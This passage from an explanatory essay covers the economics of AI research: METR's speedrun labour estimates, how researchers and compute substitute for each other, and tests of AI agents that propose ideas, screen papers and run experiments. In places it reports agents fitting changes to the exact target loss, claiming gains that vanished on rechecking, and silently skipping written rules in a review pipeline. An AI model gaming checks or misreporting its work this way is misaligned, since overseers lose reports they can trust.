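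The contributors' total for the six records was 1.58 times the model's. METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by this factor, which raised 10 hours per 1 percent to 16. Because the factor came from the interviews, the 16 hours doesn't independently confirm the 14 from the interviews. The factor's 95 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone puts the total labour anywhere between about 1,100 and 2,700 hours. All six records were set after the price had jumped, so the early figure of $200 rests only on the model's judgment, corrected with a factor from the later period.

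The model's estimates also imply that an imported change takes about 2 hours per 1 percent and an invented one roughly eight times as long. This ratio is even less certain, because METR told the model how it had classified each record and that inventions require more exploration than imports. The model could have produced a large gap just by following these instructions. The gap does not appear in the interviews, where the three records that drew clearly on outside papers took about 17 hours per 1 percent and the other three about 13. Six records are too few to settle the question, but the gap in the model's estimates may be due more to most imports happening early in the contest than to the effort of inventing.

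### Was the price really flat?

METR infers that the hours needed for a given gain stayed steady, because neither the average gain per record nor the model's average estimate of hours per record showed a trend. The estimates also did not correlate with the size of the gain, which METR takes as a sign that the model was not simply guessing the hours from the result. However, estimates that had little to do with the real hours would produce the same pattern.

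The method is also least able to detect the cost of failed attempts, which should rise if good ideas become scarcer, because the code contains only the successes. For example, anyone who worked on the speedrun in the quiet months of early 2025 without setting a record added nothing to METR's total, so the contest's worst stretch does not appear expensive. Under METR's formula, a β of 0.5 would raise the cost by 41 percent when speed doubles, and estimates this rough could easily miss that.

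If the price really was flat, there would also be a fairly ordinary explanation, which is that contestants kept getting new ideas from outside research. Record 38 used a better method for Muon's central step, taken from a 2025 paper, and contestants gained 2.4 percent in July 2025 from a new version of PyTorch. Ideas get harder to find when the supply is fixed, but other researchers were adding to this supply at no charge to the contestants. β could then be near zero for the contest and much higher for the field that supplies it.

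### The jump in October 2026

None of METR's later records cut the time by more than about 8 percent. The next nine records after April 2026 made similarly small cuts and brought the time to 67.6 seconds. Then one record, which combined several changes, cut it by 41 percent to 39.9 seconds, and on 28 October Brunborg reported 6.7 seconds, a further cut of 83 percent.

He used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists the tokens that most often followed each short sequence. The language model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps because small models are bad at remembering text they have seen only a few times. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other texts that occurred only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, the loss was between 3.4 and 4.6 without hints and between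 0.03 and 0.19 with them. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

At METR's rate of 16 hours per 1 percent improvement, this record would have taken about 2,800 hours, more than METR's estimate for the whole contest up to April. That is 70 weeks of full-time work, so the record almost certainly took far less time. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 30 percent of all progress since May 2024. Like Stockfish's jump in 2020, it fits a heavy-tailed distribution of ideas, and METR estimated its rate from a period without such a jump.

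Another reading is that Brunborg found a resource the rules left open, because they fix the chips, the loss and the text to be predicted but not the amount of training text. His table draws on more than three times as much text as Karpathy's original run, and the neural network would probably miss the target without the table. Counting which words follow which is one of the oldest methods of language modelling, but he had to see that it could be combined with a modern network and build the table fast enough. It is hard to say whether this step should be measured on the same scale as a 1 percent gain from better tuning.

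### What carries over to larger models

Each gain in the speedrun is measured for one small model, one loss and one machine, and some records depend on exactly these conditions. One record cut the time by 0.4 percent by ruling out impossible continuations of a token during the model's final test, which did not improve what the model had learned. Another set a limit in the attention software to match the lengths of documents in FineWeb. In 2025, a new timing method and a new version of PyTorch together added almost five seconds to the official time of one record, more than most single ideas were saving.

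METR cautions that training a model of 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with over 100 billion. Contestants have no reason to care whether their ideas help elsewhere, and an idea that helps only at large scale cannot win. The speedrun therefore favours the kind of idea that Gundlach and colleagues found to matter least in the long run, and many of the most important ideas would have failed in it.

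Still, Muon spread from the speedrun to some of the largest open models. In January 2026, Willison (2026) relayed Karpathy's report that nanochat, his program for training a small chatbot, could now match the original GPT-2 XL on 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun. The nanochat run takes over 100 times as long as the speedrun record at the time, so at least some of the ideas still work at a larger scale. Nobody has published the cost of finding out which ones do, and METR's figure of $2,500 for a 1 percent gain does not include it.

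## Whether people or compute limit research more

The two speedrun contributors ran short of ideas before they ran short of compute, but a group that tests ideas on models the size of Moonlight could easily run short of compute first. To some extent, people and compute can replace each other. A careful researcher can learn from one well-chosen run what a careless one learns from five, and a group with plenty of chips can try ideas without thinking hard about which ones will work. If a field's supply of chips is fixed, whether hiring helps depends on how far people can replace compute.

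### Combining researchers and compute in one formula

Economists usually describe the combination with a formula in which $L$ is the number of researchers, $K$ is their experiment compute and $F$ is the research effort the two produce together:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight of compute, $\gamma$, is between 0 and 1. $F$ replaces the number of researchers in the idea production function, so the rate of progress depends on $F^{\lambda}$ and the duplication effect still applies.

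The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about $\sigma$ percent more compute per researcher. When $\sigma$ is 0, the two are used in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute. Between 0 and 1, they are complements, so each added researcher helps less than the last, and output has a ceiling if compute is fixed. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough researchers could make up for almost any shortage of compute. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, in which output has no ceiling but each input still has diminishing returns.

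The table shows how research effort changes when a laboratory adds researchers and keeps its compute fixed. This illustration assumes equal weights for the two inputs and starts from one unit of each. Two of the values of $\sigma$, 0.61 and 2.58, come from recent economic studies.

| Researchers | $\sigma$ = 0 | $\sigma$ = 0.61 | $\sigma$ = 1 | $\sigma$ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
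| 10 times | 1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 2.7 | 10 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

With $\sigma$ at 0.61, the exponent on $L$ is negative, so the researchers' term shrinks toward zero as their number grows. If compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weights, effort approaches a limit of about three times its starting level. The limit is 1.9 times if compute has two thirds of the weight and 5.6 times if it has one third.

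In the first row, a laboratory that doubles its staff gets 36 percent more effort in one case and 47 percent more in another. That gap would be easy to miss in noisy data, which makes $\sigma$ hard to measure. The disagreement over $\sigma$ has large consequences only when one input grows many times faster than the other.

### An estimate from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated how researchers and compute combined in computer vision between 2012 and 2021. They studied 151 published models for two standard tasks, classifying images and locating objects in them. They measured each model's progress against the earlier models that researchers used as baselines at the time, and estimated the compute used to train it. They measured each team's skill with the internal score of a neural network, which they trained to predict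 a paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from the authors' past records.

The estimates are based on an assumed Cobb–Douglas formula. With the two tasks combined, doubling the compute was associated with 11 to 13 percent faster progress, and doubling the team's skill with 21 to 23 percent. Across all the estimates, a laboratory that divided its research budget optimally would have put 29 to 44 percent of it into compute. In most American science and engineering, equipment takes less than 20 percent.

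Besiroglu and colleagues then checked whether $\sigma$ was 1, and their estimates clustered tightly around that value. But the check uses an approximation that is accurate only when $\sigma$ is close to 1, so it would show a small departure better than a large one. The compute figures also cover only the training of the published model, not the earlier experiments, which a shortage of chips would affect most.

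### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at the companies themselves. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had no measure of research output, so they reasoned from prices. If a company gets its research done as cheaply as it can, the formula implies

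$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is a researcher's pay and $r$ is the price of compute. Suppose compute halves in price relative to pay. A company with $\sigma$ at 2.58 would then use six times as much compute per researcher, one with $\sigma$ at 1 would use twice as much, and one with $\sigma$ at 0 would change nothing. In the data, compute per employee rose steeply as compute became cheaper, and Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this reading, people can replace compute quite easily.

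They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, so total FLOPs alone are not enough. They measured this input as research compute divided by the compute the company used to train its models that year. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments near full size.

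Both estimates describe the same events. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while the leading model grows to need 1,000 times as many FLOPs, so an experiment at the leading model's size costs 100 times more. Meanwhile, the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If we use the price of a FLOP, compute got cheaper and the company switched to it, which suggests that compute and people are substitutes. If we use the price of an experiment, compute got more expensive and the company still spent a larger share on it because it could not do without experiments, which suggests that they are complements.

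The data are too poor to settle which description is right. The headcounts mix researchers with operations and product staff, and for most companies Whitfill and Wu estimated pay from job postings and salary websites. Their weakest figure is research compute, which they assumed was one third of training compute for every company in every year. That ratio comes from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that research used more compute than training, because final training runs made up only about a tenth of research and development compute.

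An error in this ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, because it would shift all the points equally, but a changing ratio would bias both estimates. Assuming a constant ratio is especially awkward for the second estimate, because it makes the number of full-size experiments identical in every year. Training compute also appears on both sides of that estimate's equation, which helps explain why it accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data, so the close fit is little reason to trust it.

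Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because a company that learns to use compute better may both buy more of it and pay its researchers more. To allow for this, Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using local pay for skilled workers, which one AI company can hardly influence, and got 2.77 and 0.13. Their other checks left the second estimate at or below zero. The first stayed above 1 in most of them but dropped to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an estimate below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes, and 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

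Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate. Instead, the estimate changed completely. That is a good reason to doubt the first version, though the constructed figures for research compute could have produced the same result.

The disagreement is about how small an experiment researchers can trust. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a multiplier. If a run at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run 1,000 useful experiments with the compute of one full-size run. They treat the multiplier as constant, but researchers can probably raise it. Lourie and colleagues did so by tuning small models thoroughly, which replaced compute with labour. This substitution has limits, since more thought about the smaller runs might not have predicted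 HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters.

### Where the figure of 0.61 comes from

Other economists choose a value for $\sigma$ instead of estimating it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, taken from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation by AI would affect the whole economy. Users of *GATE* can set the strength of complementarity, for which Tadepalli gives a range of 0.17 to 0.83. Two other models of AI and growth use 0.5 and 0.67. All of these values draw on estimates of how machines replace workers across the economy, and Tadepalli says that no estimate exists for AI research.

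The figure also applies to a different question. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks. AI systems can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. The compute in the model runs the AI systems, and $\sigma$ describes how far plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. Tadepalli notes that the model omits experiment compute, and calls such compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

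People are therefore the scarce input in this model. If AI systems can do half the tasks in unlimited amounts, the human researchers all move to the other half, which doubles the human effort on each of those tasks. The abundant AI work raises output by a further factor of about three. Total research effort then stops at about 5.9 times its old level, even if the laboratory has idle chips, until AI systems learn to do more of the tasks.

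Tadepalli used the model to ask whether progress could keep speeding up with a fixed number of people and chips. It did in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli cautions that this is not a probability, since the simulations cover the range of published estimates. Uncertainty about $\sigma$ accounted for about 2 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome, compared with 45 percent for the rate at which AI systems become cheaper to run. But $\sigma$ does matter in Whitfill and Wu's model, where experiments can run short. In that model, a value below 1 stops the acceleration unless past progress by itself makes new ideas come faster and faster, which they consider implausible.

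### What budgets reveal

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list experiment compute as one of five inputs that could hold research back, along with human labour, compute for running AI systems, training compute and data. Whitfill and Wu are co-authors, and the paper calls their earlier findings on $\sigma$ inconclusive.

A company's spending can be used to estimate how much its research depends on compute and on staff. If the company splits its budget as well as it can, 1 percent more of an input raises research effort by 1 percent times that input's share of spending. Tadepalli cites a 2025 analysis that puts compute at about two thirds of research spending. On that figure, 1 percent more compute raises effort by about 0.67 percent, and 1 percent more staff raises it by about 0.33 percent. Companies may misjudge the split, but Cunningham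 and colleagues point out that the shares still reflect what their managers believe.

If a company can move money freely between salaries and chips, the last dollar spent on either buys the same amount of progress, because if chips gave more, the company would have moved money to them already. Neither people nor compute then limits its research more at the margin. But a university group with a grant for two students cannot easily spend that money on a cluster instead, and a hobbyist cannot hire anyone.

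A two-thirds share is also well above the 29 to 44 percent that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated for computer vision. Under Cobb–Douglas, the best split of spending does not change when prices do, so if the share rose while compute became cheaper, $\sigma$ could be above 1. But the share could equally have risen because language models need larger experiments than image classifiers did. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because of the same ambiguity.

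Cunningham and colleagues also roughly calculated whether AI systems now speed up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and found that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold speedup from its AI systems, which had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9 percent a point, and the economists think the fourfold figure is too high. The calculation assumes that the number of researchers and the compute for experiments both triple each year, so it is a poor guide to a case in which AI labour grows a hundredfold and the chips for experiments do not. The outcome in that case depends on $\sigma$.

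Two of the co-authors write in a note on METR's website that the evidence for any possible bottleneck is not "overwhelming" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Data that laboratories could release

Much of this uncertainty exists because outsiders lack figures that companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for spending on experiments by area and over time, staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and spending on AI systems that assist with research. They found no public data on the last of these. They also want total research spending and a price index, because the price of chips falls every year but researchers' pay does not.

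A company could measure $\sigma$ directly by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest proposal is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The question about doubling both inputs is a good one, because doubling both doubles $F$. If managers expected progress to speed up by much less than a factor of two, the shortfall would measure the duplication effect. The other two questions would show which input managers currently value more, but they would help little in estimating $\sigma$. Doubling the researchers gives 1.36 times the effort if $\sigma$ is 0.61 and 1.41 times if it is 1, and no manager can guess that precisely. Asking about ten times as many researchers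 would work better, since the answers would range from 2.1 to 4.6, though managers would have less experience to go on.

### Why researchers disagree about what is scarce

Researchers differ on what matters most for progress. Rich Sutton, a prominent reinforcement learning researcher, wrote in 2019 that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". Besiroglu and colleagues quote him to explain why AI research takes so much equipment. But Sutton was comparing methods that exploit compute with methods that build in human knowledge, so his remark doesn't settle whether a particular laboratory should hire people or buy chips. One of the speedrun contributors thought ideas were the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, adding people or chips could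 help less than expected.

Surveys of researchers have not settled whether people or compute limit research more. The surveys that Cunningham and colleagues review ask how much AI tools raise people's output. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These figures do not show whether a lack of ideas or a lack of chips was holding respondents back.

Whether people or compute limit research more depends on the size of the test, so people who disagree about it can each be right about their own work. Suppose an idea takes $3,600 of labour, the average for the speedrun contributors' records, and testing it takes ten runs.

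| Size of each run | Compute for ten runs | Compute's share of the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun model, April 2026 | $4 | 0.1% |
| 1.2 billion parameters | $2,600 | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters | $23,000 | 86% |
| Moonlight | $1.8 million | 99.8% |

These figures are illustrative, since a large run also needs more labour than a small one. Still, halving the price of chips would save a speedrun contestant about $2 per idea and nearly halve the cost of an idea tested at Moonlight's size.

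The same arithmetic leads to different answers for hobbyists and academic groups. A hobbyist with eight H100s can do more than 7,000 speedrun runs in a week, far more than one person could find a use for, and would say they have more compute than ideas. A university group of ten people with the same machine can give each member about one run a week at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, the whole group gets about one run a week. Its members would probably say that they have more ideas than compute.

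In a large laboratory, the people who propose and screen ideas can feel short of good ones while those who decide which ideas get a full-size test feel short of chips. With 20,000 H100s for experiments, a laboratory could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model more than a million times a year. If each idea took ten runs, 1,000 researchers would each need more than two new ideas a week to keep the chips busy. The same chips could do only about 16 runs a year the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

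Recent growth rates suggest that compute is becoming more plentiful for researchers who can test their ideas in small runs and scarcer for those who need full-size runs. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading laboratories has grown by 2 to 3 times a year, the world's AI computing capacity by about 3.3 times, and the compute used to train notable models by 4 to 5 times. These estimates cover different companies and periods, so combining them gives only a rough picture. If a single laboratory grew at the middle of those ranges, its compute per researcher would rise by about 30 percent a year, but the number of full-size runs per researcher would fall by about 70 percent, so researchers who need such runs would wait longer for a turn.

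## AI systems that propose, read and test ideas

Language models now do some of the work at every stage of research. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that run in a loop and can use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Agents could help by proposing ideas in a field that is short of them and by searching a literature too large for people to read in full. Agents that run experiments save researchers' time, but the experiments need as many chips as before.

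### Proposing ideas for 19 cents

In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) built the Creative AI Researcher (CAR), which collects up to 20 papers on a topic. A language model picks out the papers' problems, methods and results and links them into a network. An agent then develops a proposal through four kinds of move, one of which connects two unlinked items by inventing a concept that joins them. For unsupervised learning, for example, CAR joined HuBERT, a speech model, to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

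Each idea cost about $0.19 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, and about $0.04 with GLM-5.2, a cheaper model from Z.ai. The $0.19 figure excludes the cost of building the network and some failed attempts. The team compared CAR with four other methods on 40 topics from across the sciences, with five ideas per topic. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, with scores out of 10.

| Method | Cost per idea | Originality | Feasibility | How distinct its five ideas are |
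|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple prompt | Not recorded | 6.38 | 4.38 | 6.15 |
| The AI Scientist | $0.05 | 4.69 | 7.90 | 6.19 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | $0.05 | 6.13 | 6.02 | 7.11 |
| Research Ideation Agent | $0.16 | 7.16 | 4.37 | 7.97 |
| CAR | $0.19 | 6.75 | 4.97 | 8.28 |

No method led on both originality and feasibility. The AI Scientist scored highest on feasibility, perhaps partly because it mostly proposed studies and datasets instead of new methods. CAR's four moves may matter little, since an agent that revised its ideas freely did about as well.

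All the scores in the table come from three language models, made by companies other than those behind the generators, and no human rated the ideas. To check the judges, Yu and colleagues had them rate 98 proposals that experts had rated in an earlier study. The correlation with the experts was 0.36 to 0.38 for originality and 0.39 for a second measure, in which the judges first saw the ten most closely related papers. These correlations are weak, but the experts did not agree much with one another either; the comparable figure for them was about 0.42, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.61. The 98 proposals all concerned language processing, and the team had also used them to develop the second measure.

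A weak judge can still be useful when ideas are this cheap. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.39 with quality. A laboratory could generate 100 ideas for about $19 and test only the one with the highest score. On average, that idea would be about one standard deviation better than a random one (0.39 times 2.51, the expected best of 100 draws in standard deviations). Testing four random ideas and keeping the best would do about as well. Generating 200 ideas instead of 100 would add less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so beyond this point a better judge would help more than additional ideas. The calculation is optimistic, because the experts rated the proposals on paper and their ratings may be poor predictors of which ideas work.

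Yu and colleagues did test some ideas, using a second agent that wrote the code and ran the experiments. On eight small machine learning tasks, CAR won 75 percent of its comparisons with other methods. The AI Scientist-v2, which used the same second agent, won 56 percent, although the two systems' average improvements were almost the same. In one task, the score rose after CAR proposed a change to how the model trained, but none of the 100 saved versions of the code contained the change, so the gain came from something else. Runs that tested three ideas took a median of 35 hours on one A100 chip. Even if the chip rents for only $1 an hour, that is about $12 an idea, some 60 times the cost of generating it.

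If many researchers ask the same model for ideas, the duplication effect could get worse. In the last column of the table, the simple prompt produced the least distinct ideas. It was sent to GPT-5.4 five times with no memory of earlier answers, much as five researchers might send it. A stripped-down version of CAR, which proposed an idea in one step from the same papers as the full system, scored 8.19, almost as high as the full system. The variety therefore seems to come mainly from giving the model papers to read. The choice of model matters too, since GLM-5.2 scored 7.94 with the simple prompt.

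Dividing the work may also help. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents formed three teams that worked on the architecture, the optimizer and the training schedule of a small language model. Their seven improvements came from different parts of the program, although most adjusted an existing setting.

### Reading: good at sorting, poor at finding

Models' success at reading the literature differs greatly between screening, where a person supplies a list of papers and the model decides which are relevant, and searching, where the model has to find the papers itself.

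Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, tested 11 models on titles and abstracts from three topics in materials science. Experts had labelled 200 to 440 papers on each topic. The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of relevant papers a model kept and the share of irrelevant papers it dropped. The best model scored between 0.96 and 0.98, and seven of the 11 scored above 0.90 on every topic. One of the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could screen 10,000 papers in about three and a half minutes for $41. A person judging two papers a minute would need 83 hours.

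At that price, screening the 15,731 papers from the latest NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR would cost about $64. Suppose 50 of them are relevant to a researcher, and the model correctly classifies 97 percent of both the relevant and the irrelevant papers. It would keep 48 or 49 of the 50, along with about 470 irrelevant ones. At two abstracts a minute, the researcher could check those in a little over four hours, whereas checking all 15,731 would take about 131. Machine learning abstracts may be harder to judge than those on materials, but even a much less accurate model would save most of that time.

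AI agents do less well at searching for papers. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 21 percent of the papers that experts had cited. In a later test, three newer agents found at most 25 percent, and they gained mainly by listing more papers, many of them marginal. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a narrower test with 19 references on a heart-muscle protein. The leading agent missed about half, and an agent designed for literature search found 30 percent.

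Agents have trouble finding papers partly because of how they search. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six agents questions that required reasoning about a collection of 200,000 papers, and all six struggled. For one agent, an old keyword-matching formula worked about 30 percent better than search tools built on language models, because the agent wrote its queries as strings of keywords. Like a person's keyword searches, such queries will miss a paper that uses another name for the same idea.

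The papers that matter most for new ideas may be the hardest to find. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a piece of research. About half of those papers did not appear in any of an agent's searches, and the agents left many of the others out of their final lists. In *SciNet* (2026), the best system's top 50 results included under 2 percent of the papers that counted as novel and under 5 percent of those that counted as disruptive. These shares may be low partly because 50 results cannot cover much of a long list.

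These tests probably make agents look worse than they are, because they use human reference lists as the right answer. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a language model judged only 51 percent of the papers that people had cited to be at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88 percent of those in the best automated selections. If half of a typical reference list is marginal, an agent that finds a quarter of the list may have found as much as half of the relevant papers. In the same study, a system that read the whole query paper and followed up its references found about ten times as many of the right papers as a plain keyword search did.

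Agents may also fail without anyone noticing. *PARIS* (2026) describes a system for writing systematic reviews. Its agents sometimes silently skipped rules that existed only as written instructions. In one run, the first round of searching covered only the first page of results for each query, and different agents counted 13 and 19 studies when their counts should have matched.

It is uncertain whether such tools widen or narrow what researchers read. Li and colleagues used a model to repeat a search for papers with data on the density of glass. People had found 48 papers in seven research fields. Starting from a deliberately broad keyword search, the model found 205 in 38 fields, including all seven original fields. But in some of the searches that *ScholarCatalyst* traces, the agents' follow-up queries narrowed to a subtopic and missed the papers they needed. Neither study tracked what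 researchers read or cited afterwards.

The greater risk is that everyone uses the same tool. If it chose the same 250 papers for 50,000 researchers, the whole group would have read both papers in only about 31,000 pairs, the same number as one person. But a model can also compare papers that nobody has read together. Two specialities with 2,000 papers each have 4 million pairs between them, and checking every pair at Li and colleagues' price per abstract would cost about $16,000, or somewhat more because a pair has more text than one abstract. If the model marked 1 percent of the pairs as promising, someone would have to sort 40,000 proposals.

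### METR's agents on the speedrun

In July 2026 METR reported what six models achieved on the NanoGPT speedrun without human help. They started from record 78, at 85.56 seconds. Each model had 32 H100s and up to $10,000 to spend over five days on its own running costs and its experiments. METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. The reruns matter because an agent that keeps the best of many noisy results will appear to make progress even if it has found nothing.

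Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1 percent faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, showed gains during their runs that disappeared when METR rechecked them. In most runs, experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 percent of the cost.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes from the two best models and would have accepted only some of them, accounting for roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. One good change gave a larger share of the training schedule to the final stage, which uses longer passages of text. In another, GPT-5.5 found from its own logs that loading the text was slow and rewrote the loading code. The maintainer rejected changes that worked only because they were fitted to the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the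 target.

An earlier attempt had a similar result. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) had o3, an older OpenAI model, write about 900 versions of the speedrun program. The best version cut the August 2025 record from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, or 1.4 percent, mainly by storing some large matrices in a less precise number format.

### Why the gains flatten

METR explains the pattern by comparing it to picking apples. Agents quickly and cheaply pick the apples on the lower branches, but more time does not help them reach the higher ones. People are slower but can reach more of the tree. Running an agent twice therefore does not double the gain, because the second run finds mostly the same apples.

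The agents' behaviour fits this account. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of which rearranged the same few settings. Opus 4.8 tried dozens more settings after the last change it kept. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help little with other models. Human contributors more often change the architecture or the way the program uses the hardware.

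METR sums up an agent's ability as its expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it people are. Suppose an agent can find a total gain of $G$ percent, and that its gain approaches this limit at a rate set by $k$, in dollars. With METR's estimate of $2,500 in human labour for each 1 percent, the horizon $x$ satisfies

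$$G\left(1 - e^{-x/k}\right) = \frac{x}{2500}$$

If $G$ is 1.5 and $k$ is $1,000, the horizon is about $3,650. Halving the agent's cost, so that $k$ is $500, raises the horizon only to about $3,750, while doubling the gain within the agent's reach raises it to about $7,500. METR's real curves flattened less abruptly than the formula's curve, because the newer models kept gaining about the same amount from each doubling of spending. But METR also concluded that a more economical setup would cut the cost without adding much to the gain.

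A sensible manager would stop the agent well before the horizon, once the next dollar would produce as much gain if spent on a person as on the agent. In the first example, that happens after about $1,300, when the agent has found a gain of 1.1 percent. The same gain would have cost $2,750 in human labour, so the agent saves about $1,400.

The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost, which is very uncertain.

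| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models changes in the first row. Agents may also look worse here than on a fresh problem, because record 78 already included some changes that AI systems had found, and METR tested only agents working alone. If an agent's gains stopped shrinking faster than people's, the two curves would not cross and the horizon would no longer be meaningful. If that held across all the main parts of AI research, METR would consider it automated research by many definitions.

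### Prime Intellect's longer runs

Prime Intellect, which trains models and builds tools for research agents, has published two accounts of its own experiments. Both used a branch of the speedrun in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and whoever needs the fewest training steps wins.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $28,000 at $2 an hour. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. It did so by combining optimizer variants that people had published, including some from the contest during those weeks. Staff stepped in around 100 times, mostly to check progress. When the company required every idea to pass a novelty check in one phase, neither agent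 could improve on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The runs started from a tuned version of Muon that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest human claim was 2,600 steps. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Length of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
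| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed about 82 percent of the gap to the human claim, far more than METR's results would suggest, but it had an easier starting point. A tuned baseline leaves more known improvements to add than the 78th record does, and a model can recall published methods without internet access. METR abandoned some earlier runs because Opus 4.7, starting from an old record, referred to later speedrun improvements by name.

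Prime Intellect concluded that none of the runs had produced a fundamentally new method and that "the models all find similar ideas". The models came from several companies, so this similarity is broader than the one Yu and colleagues measured. The models differed in how carefully they experimented. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, sometimes when their own programming error had caused the bad result. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests, removed changes that no longer helped and retried failed ideas after the training recipe had changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together.

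The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, more than the gap between the top two models at that point. For most models, the company started at least three runs and continued only the most promising. *Prime Agent* (2026) found that the choice of software around the model had a small effect on the final records compared with the noise.

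Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in agents that do research well, so its negative finding about novelty is more credible than its impressive step counts. It also reports that another group, Intology, found that agents recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress on a similar task.

*Athanor* (October 2026) reports a similar result. A team of four agents took a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, through post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. After 104 hours and about $12,000, the model scored 67.3 on six tasks, against 66.5 for the version released by Qwen's developer. On a second, held-out set of tasks, it scored 48.2 against 47.9. The agents combined known methods and fixed problems that they found through measurement. These results come from Athanor's own developers, and they show agents catching up with an existing result.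 Doing so for $12,000 is still valuable for anyone who cannot afford a post-training team.

### What the laboratories claim

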